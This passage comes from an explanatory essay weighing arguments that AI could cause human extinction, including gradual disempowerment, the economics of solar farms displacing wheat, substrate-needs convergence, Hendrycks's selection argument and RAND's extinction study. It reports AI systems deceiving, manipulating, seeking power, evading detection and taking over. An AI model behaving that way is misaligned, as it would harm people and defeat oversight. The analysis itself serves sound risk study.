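The nearest real example is the rentier state, a country that lives on income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can ignore most citizens as long as they keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, goes further and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards and spend much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies for their citizens. The oil states are good evidence that people whose taxes a government doesn't need have little say in how it governs, but not that it will let them starve. However, oil monarchies still need human soldiers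 and officials, and an automated state might not.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them. Useful ones, such as recipes and money, often spread because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ones could also spread, but a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, pass on and respond to cultural material themselves. An ideology hostile to human life could survive without human followers in a culture sustained by machines.

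Their example of an idea that suits machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in later models' training data. Models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, will adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. However, Sydney spread mostly through people who found it funny or alarming, which weakens the example.

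Tom Davidson, a researcher known for his work on AI-enabled coups, makes a related reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that if people still have most of the money, they will still decide which culture finds an audience. He expects those who fall for harmful material to visibly do badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing, though he doesn't think this guarantees a good result. The cultural part of the argument explains why people might come to accept, or fail to notice, what was happening to their incomes and rights, but it doesn't describe a way for them to die.

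### How the pressure spreads

States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these same connections can also transmit harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence the law and public attitudes. AI companies would have similar means and a similar motive to oppose limits on automation.

Fixing one system can also overload another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but people now depend on the state for their food while the state relies on them less and less. If the payments stop, anyone living entirely on them has no wage to fall back on.

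The process would feel like success to the people who began it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which the first firms and politicians to rely on AI win customers and elections, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board overrules its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the advisers had the better strategy. 80,000 Hours considers the problem potentially very important but is very unsure how likely it is.

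Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring how much influence people still have. But they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A country that held back its own AI would risk falling behind countries that did not. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and Kasirzadeh's as part of a separate dispute about whether people would notice and resist in time.

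### Earlier versions of the argument

Paul Christiano described a similar decline, which he called "going out with a whimper", in his March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expected AI to become very good at achieving easily measured goals, such as higher profits or fewer reported crimes, but much less good at achieving what people actually want, such as useful products or real safety. Police forces would reduce complaints partly by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers would persuade them that they had influence when they had none.

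That part of the essay describes only a loss of control, and nobody has to die in it. It ends with humanity spreading through the stars while present human values are a minor force among many. People die in the essay's other scenario, where AI systems that seek influence stop cooperating during a crisis and automated institutions fail one after another. That scenario is not a mundane route because it is a single sudden event.

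In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Andrew Critch put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He assigned 35 percentage points to an early loss of control over one of the first AI systems to match people in general ability. He assigned the other 50 to a slower process he calls industrial dehumanization, in which companies automate one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain each other without people as workers or customers. He expected 40 of those 50 points to fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

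Critch lists the causes of death as pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or all three. War isn't an ordinary by-product of industry, so even his own figures put the chance of extinction by ordinary means somewhat below 50%. He doesn't break the 50% down by cause or derive it from anything, so it is best read as one experienced forecaster's judgement.

Critch's explanation also differs from Kulveit's. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept machines as humanity's successors, knowing that this will lead to human extinction, and to grow more powerful by helping it along. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, more than 1% and perhaps as many as 10% of whom seemed to feel this way. In his account, AI systems may obey their owners perfectly, but some owners don't mind if everyone dies. That makes the deaths less accidental than the term "industrial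 dehumanization" suggests. A reader commenting on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, and thought the harder problem would be getting them to agree that it was coming.

Others attribute the trend to competition among the machines themselves. Dan Hendrycks, for instance, argues that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems.

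### Starvation without intent to kill

In their taxonomy, Critch and Tsimerman classify the story in which solar panels replace farms as unintentional. If several parties in a scenario intend to kill, they classify it by whichever party comes first on a list that begins with states and ends with AI. A scenario counts as intentional even if the intent covered only some of the people who die. If a state set out to destroy one enemy and the war killed nearly all of humanity, they would still call the result intentional, much as a court treats someone who aims at one person and shoots another.

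This rule lets Critch and Tsimerman class the story as unintentional even though its machines deliberately kill violent protesters as pests. Most people in the story die of hunger and other side effects of the machine economy, which would have killed them without any protest. The story counts as a mundane route only because of the hunger and the pollution.

The plot relies on changes in law as much as on technology. Many of the household robots have been trained to argue that they are sentient, and some countries go beyond granting them rights and ban owning intelligent robots as a form of slavery. Robots that work for themselves pledge their earnings to charity and pay their makers only small dividends. A tiny fraction of people still earn income from machines, in places where they can legally own them.

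These details explain why people in the story have neither wages nor profits when farming stops being profitable. Without the ban on ownership, somebody would own the robots, and at least the owners could buy food. The story doesn't explain why none of the robots' charity reaches the hungry.

### Wheat or solar panels

Present prices show how close the farmland step is. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) put the 2025 wheat yield at 53.3 bushels an acre in USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2025). The October 2026 edition, USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026), expects farmers to receive $6.30 a bushel in the 2026–27 season. There are 2.47 acres in a hectare, so a hectare of wheat brings in:

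53.3 × 2.47 × $6.30 ≈ $830 a year

A hectare of wheat brings in less in a bad year. RFD News' *USDA Wheat Cuts Trigger Rally in Grain Markets* (2026) reported a forecast of 47.6 bushels an acre for the 2026 winter wheat crop, which would be worth about $740 a hectare at the same price.

For solar power, *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV* (2022) used satellite images to measure the land that large American solar plants occupy. As DP Tribune reports the results, a hectare produces about 970 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year with panels that turn to follow the Sun, and 1,100 with fixed panels, which stand closer together. According to PV Tech's *Solar PPA prices in Q1 2026 fall in Europe* (2026), the average price in new North American solar contracts was $64.49 per MWh in the first quarter of 2026. It then fell by 4.8%, according to LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index,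 Q2 2026* (2026), which makes it about $61.40. A hectare of turning panels therefore brings in:

970 MWh × $61.40 ≈ $60,000 a year

That is roughly 70 times the revenue from wheat, or about 80 times with fixed panels. If only revenue mattered, nobody would grow wheat on land where they could put panels.

Building the panels uses up nearly all of the difference. Berkeley Lab (2025), a US government research laboratory, put the average cost of power from large solar plants at $60 per MWh in 2024 before tax credits. At that cost, panels that turn to follow the sun would leave about $1,400 a hectare, which a fall of less than 3% in the price of power would wipe out. The comparison is rough because the cost figure is two years older than the price figure, but it shows why not every farmer switches to solar despite the huge revenue. With tax credits, the cost falls to $41 per MWh and the surplus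 rises to around $20,000 a hectare, so tax law already has a large effect on whether fields are used for crops or panels.

Demand for electricity is also far too low to require covering all farmland with solar panels. American farmers harvested wheat from about 37 million acres in 2025. Covered in panels, that land would produce more than three times as much electricity as the country uses, and the price of power would collapse long before all of it was covered. At the same output per hectare, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would produce nearly 50 times the electricity that humanity now uses. Demand would have to double between five and six times to need it all.

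Machines would also have better places to build than farmland. Solar panels don't need fertile soil and produce more in strong sun, so a desert is often a better site than a wheat field. Berkeley Lab found that solar plants in the sunniest American regions run at 31% of full capacity on average, against 17% in the least sunny. But flat fields near power lines are convenient, and Energy Central's *US study maps utility-scale solar land use with new AI framework* reports that 38% of the more than 700 American solar farms in one survey stand on former cropland. The amount of cropland converted so far is far too small to threaten the food supply.

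A hectare of wheat at the 2025 yield produces about 3.6 tonnes of grain, enough calories for about 13 people for a year if they ate all of it. They now pay the farmer about $64 each a year for that grain. Suppose machines could build solar panels for almost nothing, while the machine economy grew so fast that power still sold at today's price. The land could then earn $60,000 a year under panels. To keep it growing wheat, the 13 people would have to match that income by paying about $4,600 each a year, or nearly $13 a day. Many people in rich countries could afford that, but more than half of humanity lives on less than that amount a day.

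So even very cheap panels would not starve everyone. For that to happen, demand from machines would have to grow dozens of times over, enough to cover the deserts and then the fields with panels. People would also have to be too poor to bid for food, which depends on who owns the land and the machines. A farmer who owned a field would get rich from the panels on it and could buy bread as long as anyone still grew wheat. The law would also have to allow this. Many governments restrict building on farmland, subsidise farmers and hold grain reserves, and they would have to abandon these policies or lose the power to enforce them.

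### From losing influence to dying

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, mostly explains how people would lose influence and says little about extinction. It says that people might become unable to feed themselves, and that because human flourishing takes a lot of resources, permanent disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction". But people can have little economic influence and still be fed, as most pensioners and young children are.

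People who lost their jobs and political influence would starve only if they owned nothing that brought in an income and got no food or money from any government, charity or AI system. They would also need to have lost the right to use land, because hundreds of millions of people on small farms eat much of what they grow and could live without a wage. For the species to die out, all of this would have to apply in every country, to the rich as well as the poor.

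Each condition has defenders, though few writers argue for all of them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states would lose the incentive to pay transfers. On ownership, they cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy had every advantage at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite a warning from Korinek and Stiglitz that people might become too weak to defend their property while competition from machines made necessities unaffordable. Critch and Tsimerman mostly assume the loss of ownership in their story rather than argue for it. Critch thinks the missing motive would come from people who accept human extinction.

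Duvenaud makes the fullest attempt to explain how an automated economy could first enrich people and later stop supporting them. He told Wilbin that the first phase would probably be pleasant, with cheap goods, excellent services and people living in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grew around them. The danger would come after the economy had doubled enough times for land or power to become scarce again. A few dozen people might then be living on an acre that could instead power computers running millions of digital minds, and the rest of society might come to see that as selfish or even criminal. By that time the human owners would no longer produce anything or make any decisions, and he doubts that anyone would still feel bound to respect their ownership of the land.

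Duvenaud's historical examples are the English aristocrats and kings, who once held nearly all the wealth and power and gradually lost control of both. They are good examples of lost influence, but as Duvenaud says, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and the royal family still has its palaces. The kings' decline was also not very gradual, since Parliament executed one and drove out another. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

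His estimate of 70–80% is for doom, which is broader than extinction and includes some futures in which people survive as poor digital copies. He told Wiblin that the figure would fall to 5 or 10% if he regarded a world of competing machines as valuable in itself, so most of the estimate reflects his view that such a world would be worthless. He thinks the most likely course is that humanity goes some way along this path and then loses control to misaligned AI, or to some faster takeover.

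In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson disputes the economic step. He accepts that human wages will end but points out that people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, companies can make more copies of them until those wages barely cover running costs, and governments can tax what is left at more than half. Truthful AI advisers could manage people's investments and warn them of trouble. He asks for a concrete example of a strong incentive to stop producing food, and says that whenever he tries to imagine one, the pressures look weak to him.

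He does expect most people to lose power, but to a small number of owners and officials, who would end up with nearly everything. He guesses that all humans losing power even though AI does what it is told is about a tenth as likely as that concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson's objection is much stronger against extinction than against mass death. Shares support only the people who own them, and much of the world's population owns very little. If transfers failed and the owners were indifferent, billions of people could starve while a few million rich people lived very well. That would be the worst disaster in history, but the species would survive. Humanity would die out only if the owners lost their food too, and the obedient AI systems in Kulveit's argument have no evident reason to take it from them. The owners could later lose control of those systems,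 but then the extinction would be caused by misaligned AI.

### How far machines had replaced workers by 2026

None of this can begin in earnest until machines replace most human labour, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show that happening yet. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which brings together official and industry figures, finds that AI adoption is accelerating, that investment in AI is large and concentrated in few hands, and that data centres are putting pressure on electricity supplies. But it finds that projections point to workers moving between jobs, not to a general disappearance of work. People increasingly supervise, check and take responsibility for machines' work.

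*AI and the Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that human labour is unlikely to be eliminated completely. It predicts that people will concentrate on judgement, creativity, leadership, dealing with other people and solving complex problems. This assumes that machines will never do these tasks better than people, yet AI has improved very fast at solving complex problems. Duvenaud had complained about this kind of assumption a year earlier, when he told Wilbin that most economists build models in which machines always end up complementing human workers.

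Full employment today would be weak evidence against the gradual view. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified chart, inspired by simulations by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise through the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. While some tasks still need people, the workers who do them become more valuable because the machines around them produce so much. One would therefore expect a period of good wages first, whether or not a collapse follows.

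The decline might also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a mathematical model of firms that can use people, machines or both. In one version, each firm gradually lowers its share of human workers as AI improves, and employment falls smoothly. In another, the economy has already split into firms that employ only people and firms that use only machines. A small improvement in AI can then make the machine firms cheaper and put all the human ones out of business at once. Employment figures would look steady beforehand and give little warning. The model contains no data, so it doesn't show which version is closer to the real economy.

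If people's jobs are mostly to supervise machines, as *The Agentic Economy* describes, they still have influence over the economy. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove this work, since a firm that waits for a human to approve each decision is slower than one that doesn't.

### What would be left alive

If every condition held and the last person starved, crops that can't reproduce well without farmers would mostly disappear, along with dairy cows and other animals that depend on people. Solar panels and machinery would cover the fields. But cropland covers only about an eighth of the planet's ice-free land. Pasture covers about twice as much, and an economy that had stopped supplying people would not need it for grazing. Some of it would return to scrub and forest unless the space was used for machines.

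Pollution is the most likely cause of harm to other life. The chemicals in Critch and Tsimerman's story are harmless to machines and toxic to people, and many substances that poison people also poison other mammals, birds and fish. Such pollution could wipe out many species, but it would not end all life, since some microbes thrive even in acidic mine water. Forests and oceans would die as well only if the machine economy kept expanding long after it had pushed out its last human customers.

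## The view that any self-sustaining machine population would make the Earth unlivable

The philosopher Forrest Landry argues that machines able to sustain themselves would eventually kill every living thing on Earth, even if people had first given them good goals. No other position in this debate treats the end of all organic life as inevitable. Most of the widely read accounts of the argument are by Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, and Will Petillo, who takes no side on whether it is true. They call the process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material a thing is made of, mostly silicon and metal for machines and carbon compounds in water for organisms. In *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Petillo (2024) states the thesis that it is "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life.

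The argument covers only machines that can sustain themselves without people. Ellen's fullest statement of it, *The Control Problem*, counts any fully automated economy as such a system, even if no single AI runs it. Petillo's summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), presents the argument as a chain of nine statements, which can be condensed into six steps with some of Ellen's detail added.

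1. Machine parts wear out, so a self-sufficient machine population must run the mines, chemical plants and factories that make new ones.
2. The parts vary, because the machines learn new software, change their designs and connect old parts in new ways.
3. Everything the parts do has physical effects on their surroundings. If an effect happens to help parts of one kind last or multiply, there will be more parts of that kind later.
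4. No control system can detect, predict and correct all of these effects.
5. Machines need different conditions from living cells.
6. The surroundings therefore drift towards what machines need until nothing organic can survive, whatever goals the machines began with.

Animals suffocate without oxygen, but it also rusts steel. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of a dialogue by Landry, lists oxygen and water among the things that organisms need and machines would do better without. Suppose some factories give off a waste gas that uses up the oxygen around them, and their machinery lasts slightly longer as a result. After many rounds of replacement, a larger share of the world's machinery would stand in low-oxygen air, and the air would be worse for animals, even though no machine had planned to remove the oxygen.

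### Selection without a plan

Ellen contrasts this process with instrumental convergence, which arises from planning inside the machine. Substrate-needs convergence is a form of selection that works through whatever the machine's parts do to the world, including effects that nothing in the machine represents or intends. Grace's doubt that useful AI systems would be maximisers therefore doesn't count against this argument, which applies equally to a population of obedient machines with modest goals, provided that it makes its own replacement parts.

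Ellen's favourite illustration is toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cat urine, a cat eats the rat, and the parasite gets into its next host. The parasite has no plan and no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of a much more capable animal. Ellen admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a variation that spread through a machine population might help the whole population grow. He thinks this makes matters worse, because the controls that people had built in to protect themselves would then slow growth, and selection would tend to remove them.

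Toxoplasma is good evidence that selection can lead to an intelligent host being exploited without noticing, but weaker evidence that it leads to the host being taken over completely. By Ellen's figure, about 30% of people carry the parasite, and they mostly still run their own lives. Rats also cannot inspect their own brains for parasites, whereas an AI could inspect much of its software.

### A weaker claim from the same theory

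Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also starts from natural selection, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies adapt them for different jobs, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever sell best.

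Hendrycks imagines one company that instructs its AI never to break the law and a less responsible company that instructs its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it usually does better, and other firms copy the second company. He calls the resulting agents selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense without bearing them any malice.

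In Hendrycks's account, selection acts on whole AI agents as companies and armies choose among them, and it spreads behaviour such as deception and power-seeking. In Landry's account, selection can act on any component without anyone choosing, and it spreads any physical effect that keeps the hardware going. Hendrycks thinks worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on, and his proposed remedies include regulation and more careful design of AI agents' motivations. Landry and Ellen hold that even a single aligned AI with no rivals would change in the same direction, because its own parts would compete with one another, and that the only remedy is not to build it.

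Their conclusions also differ widely. Hendrycks argues that selfish agents are likely and that humanity could lose control of its future, and he says it is hard to predict how deep the consequences would be. His argument gives no reason to expect forests or microbes to die.

His claim is much easier to support, because companies already copy each other's successful products. But this kind of selection can also favour safety. In his own example of how web browsers evolved, people abandoned Internet Explorer partly because it had a reputation for being vulnerable to attack. As long as customers do the selecting, they will select against at least the dangers they can see.

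### Whether selection could outrun error correction

Evolution by natural selection is usually slow, but Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among machine parts would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen himself puts the relevant period at "decades to centuries". His reasons are that machine life would start with working parts instead of from scratch, that standard hardware lets software spread almost instantly, and that factories can reproduce hardware in days to months. These are reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but *The Control Problem* contains no calculation that gets from them to 500 years.

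Machines could plausibly go through enough generations for the argument to work. If a generation of hardware lasted three months, 500 years would allow 2,000 of them, about as many as humans have had in the last 50,000 years. Software generations could be much shorter, and Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime. The argument depends more on how many unwanted differences survive to be copied. A human child has around 70 new mutations that no one checked, but a computer can compare a file with a hundred stored copies and restore it if a single bit has changed. Ordinary copying errors would therefore leave very little variation for selection to act on.

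Ellen accepts that machines can correct errors of this kind with high confidence. His argument relies on changes at higher levels, where it is less clear what counts as an error. Checking that a file is intact does not show whether a newly learned skill, or a new connection between two factories, will have harmful side effects. He adds that inspection selects for harmful changes it cannot detect, because it removes the others and leaves these to spread, much as spraying a field selects for resistant weeds.

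A commenter called Dakara pressed this point in the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, suggesting that a superintelligence could build 100 layers of defence, each of which would report a fault in any other. Alternatively, it could divide itself into 100 parts and let only one learn anything new. The other 99 would examine what that part proposed and replace it if its values had changed. If each of 100 independent checks missed one harmful change in ten, together they would miss one in 10¹⁰⁰. That would be more than enough against random corruption, but the checks would be much less useful against ignorance, because they would all miss a pollutant that none of them measured.

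Petillo replied that learning itself is the problem, since anything that learns is changing and therefore evolving, and "if it is evolving, then it cannot be predicted/controlled". Neither step follows. A system can change without its parts competing to be copied. And people have controlled the evolution of wheat for about ten thousand years by choosing which seeds to sow, without needing to predict every mutation.

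His better reply is that an AI that limited itself for safety's sake would probably lose out to one that somebody else had built without limits. But this argument depends on competition between AI systems, as in Hendrycks's paper, and gives no reason to think that a machine population without rivals would have to drift.

Another commenter suggested that an aligned superintelligence would shut itself down if it accepted the argument. Petillo answered that this might work in a laboratory but not after the system had spread around the world, because the parts hardest to shut down would keep running. That is a real difficulty and a good example of selection without a plan.

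### Imperfect control and adequate control

The fifth of Petillo's nine statements is that an AI would need more control to preserve its values than any system could have. Readers of his summary identified this as the crux. It is a much stronger claim than that control is never complete, because incomplete control can be enough. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring and correcting the temperature, without tracking every molecule.

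Petillo argues for the stronger claim on the grounds that some systems magnify small errors. The random motions of molecules in a gas average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit one another, even a tiny measurement error grows exponentially, and long-range prediction fails. He suggests that the world an AI would have to manage may be more like the three bodies than the gas.

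However, engineers already control a system of that kind. The James Webb Space Telescope travels with the Earth around the Sun on an unstable path, where any small uncorrected error would grow until the telescope drifted away. Its operators couldn't predict where it would be years from now if they left it alone, but they keep it in place by measuring its position and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. A system that can't be predicted far ahead can still be controlled if the controller measures the right things and corrects errors faster than they grow.

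Landry answers that controllers often don't know what the right things are. He points to the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight in January 2024, after two fatal crashes of Max aircraft had already brought much closer scrutiny. He argues that control fails wherever nobody thought to look, and that a self-sufficient AI would meet new unknowns for as long as it existed. This is a fair warning about any claim of perfect safety. But the bolts missing from the panel didn't set off a growing series of failures. Regulators grounded the aircraft, airlines inspected the same panel on the others, and flying remained very safe. Landry's argument requires errors that build up worldwide faster than anyone can find them, and the Boeing case is not an example of that.

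Petillo reduces the dispute to a formula:

y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here y is the effect of AI on the world, with positive values good, and x is the AI's capability. The exponent a represents how fast the AI's power of control grows with capability, and b represents how fast the range of things it must control grows. If a is 1 and b is 2, an AI with a capability of 10 has an effect of 10 − 100, or −90. If a is 2 and b is 1, the effect is +90. The formula is a clear way to state the disagreement, but it doesn't show whether b is larger than a, which determines whether the effect is good or bad. Petillo says the claim that b is larger "depends on complicated math involving control theory" that he does not understand well enough to write about.

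Yen's summary cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single procedure can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. In the exchange with Dakara, Landry goes further and describes a mathematical result that rules out even approximate prediction over useful periods. Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out. It also concerns all possible programs, whereas a careful builder needs to check only the programs that will run. Yen grants that such checks are possible for some programs but replies that nobody could restrict a self-modifying AI to those, which is again the point in dispute. The harm Landry has in mind also comes from physical effects such as smoke and heat, which a theorem about programs does not cover.

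When a reader asked for the proof of the crucial step, a proponent asked in reply whether the reader would recognise a proof in unfamiliar notation, and pleaded for patience. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, which Ellen posted as Remmelt in November 2024, advertised a project to express part of the reasoning in mathematics so that others could verify it. *Limits to Control*, a page he last edited in July 2025, still listed impossibility theorems among the things this research field aims to discover.

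The first three steps are well argued, and the fourth is true because no control system tracks everything. But to conclude that a self-sustaining machine population would "necessarily" make the Earth unlivable, the argument also needs the claim that no control system could track enough, which the published versions assert but do not prove.

Even a proof might show less than it seems to, because, as Ellen notes, "long term" in theory would mean infinite time. A safeguard with any constant chance of failing each year will fail eventually, but whether that matters depends on the size of the chance. If the chance is one in a thousand a year, the safeguard has about a 61% chance of lasting 500 years, compared with 99.95% if it is one in a million. The brightening Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years anyway, so a theorem about infinite time would add nothing unless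 it also gave a date. Landry and Ellen do expect the yearly chance of failure to rise as machines grow more complex, but they don't derive how fast it would rise either.

One reader of Ellen's later essay *Designing for perpetual control* objected that humanity is also a system that keeps learning and changing, so the same logic should apply to people. Petillo replied to a similar objection that people depend on the living world and suffer when they damage it, which restrains them, while machines would not be restrained in this way. This difference is real, but an aligned AI's goals would by definition give it another reason to protect living things, and the argument was supposed to show that those goals could not last.

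### Whether machines would need the whole Earth

Chip factories already need conditions that would kill a person, including toxic gas and temperatures high enough to melt silicon. They create those conditions inside sealed equipment because that is much cheaper than changing the air outside. Similarly, painting a steel beam to keep most oxygen off it is far easier than removing the roughly 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen in the atmosphere. Step five is true of the conditions inside the equipment, but the conclusion requires machines to need those conditions everywhere.

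Selection would also usually favour paint over removing oxygen from the atmosphere. If one group of machines spent energy on removing the oxygen, every other machine on Earth would benefit without spending any, so the group would gain no advantage over its rivals.

Waste is different because producing it takes no extra effort. The best precedent for Landry's argument occurred about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria that lived on sunlight gave off so much oxygen as waste that they changed the whole planet's air. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life at the time. No organism intended the change or could stop it. A new kind of life took over the surface, but microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen still live where it doesn't reach, such as in mud, in the guts of animals and deep underground.

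Yen argues that only machines could maintain a barrier between machine and organic life, and that it would have to stay perfect forever. A single pinhole, he says, would let through machines that would multiply until they had consumed everything organic. But a leak would be fatal only if nobody could repair the damage, and some invasions have been reversed, as when conservationists cleared South Georgia of rats about two centuries after ships brought them to the island.

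The barrier might be distance. Dakara suggested that the machines could move far away, since their needs conflict with ours only at close range. The usual reply is that a population doesn't make decisions as a unit. If most machines left for the asteroids and a few stayed behind, the few would have the Earth to themselves and would multiply. This evolutionary reasoning is sound only if nothing stops the machines that stay. The machines in space would have far more energy and material, and if they still had goals that favoured life, they could prevent others from spreading on Earth. The reply therefore depends on the same unproved step as before, that machines can't keep their goals.

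Yen also argues that people could never persuade machines to maintain a barrier, because human labour, thought and reproduction would be worth nothing to them. A reader named Linda pointed out that this only restates the ordinary alignment problem, in which an AI won't care about people unless somebody makes it care. Landry answered with what he calls a general theory of alignment convergence, under which two kinds of agent can stay aligned only to the degree that they share a metabolism. He offers no evidence for it, and everyday experience counts against it. People poison rats despite having nearly the same metabolism, and they keep orchids as houseplants despite having a very different one.

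Machines also need not be made of silicon. Yen concedes that carbon-based chips would be less toxic to life but says they would still compete with it for atoms and space, as people did with chimpanzees. The atoms are a poor reason for conflict, since limestone and other sedimentary rocks hold roughly 100,000 times as much carbon as all living things. Space is a better reason, but competition for space is resource capture and does not depend on a clash of substrates. Petillo asked whether the thesis would apply to creatures bioengineered to do an AI's work, and the answer was to a limited extent at most. When Dakara proposed that a superintelligence might rebuild itself from organic material, Petillo asked at what point it would stop being an artificial superintelligence. If every system that avoids the outcome no longer counts as one, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing from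 it about what people might build.

### From people to microbes

The proponents sometimes differ on the outcome. *The Control Problem* concludes that such machines would necessarily cause the extinction of all humans. *Limits to Control* defines AI safety as keeping conditions within the range that humans need to survive. Petillo's and Yen's summaries conclude that all biological life would end. Most of the reasoning concerns conditions that people cannot survive, but many other organisms are hardier. Air without oxygen would kill every mammal and bird, but many microbes would thrive in it.

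Petillo considers the objection that machines might stop before they reached the last pockets of life, once they had little left to gain. He calls this "grasping at straws" and says the sceptic must explain why any part of the living world would stay off limits forever. But the burden is on those who say all life must end to show that machines would reach every part of it. Selection doesn't push a population into places where it gains nothing, and a machine that drilled down to the microbes in deep rock would usually leave fewer copies of itself than one that stayed on the surface.

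## The view that extinction is hard and several scenarios can be set aside

Landry treats the end of life as certain once machines can sustain themselves. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, started from nearly the opposite belief. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being and concluded that it would be extremely difficult. Their study responds carefully to the dramatic scenarios, but it covers much less of the mundane route than its title suggests.

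### The RAND study

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about AI doom. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to prove themselves wrong. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count disasters that left survivors.

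RAND researchers examined three dangers that many people regard as existential and found nuclear war the least plausible cause of extinction. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less soot into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and the fallout could not cover all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, reports that the team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints" and cause extinction by nuclear war.

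The team could not rule out pandemics in the same way. Vermeer calls engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, though the team could not show that it was a likely one. The main obstacle to extinction by disease is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and an AI would have to reach them by some other means.

The third case was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Speeding up global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave nowhere on Earth where people could live. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it might refute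 the team's own hypothesis, although the team could not see clearly what AI would contribute.

From the three cases the team drew up a list of what an AI would need.

1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

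Vermeer says an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The results are less reassuring than the team's summary that extinction would be very hard to cause. The team set aside one scenario, left another open, and found a physical means of killing everyone in the third. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis easy to defend, since almost nothing about future technology is conclusive. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objected that the team gave no reason why a superintelligence would restrict itself to these three methods. That is a fair criticism of any general conclusion about AI, but it does not affect the finding on nuclear weapons, which depends on the number of warheads and how widely people are spread.

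### Why the last survivors are the hard part

A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce 8.2 billion people to 4,000, a disaster would have to kill all but about one in every two million.

Those few would be unusually hard to kill, because the people who survive a catastrophe tend to be the ones it could not easily reach, such as those on remote islands, at polar research stations or at sea. A weapon that works well in cities may not affect them. The RAND team therefore thought an AI would have to keep acting after society had collapsed, when the power stations and factories it used might also be failing.

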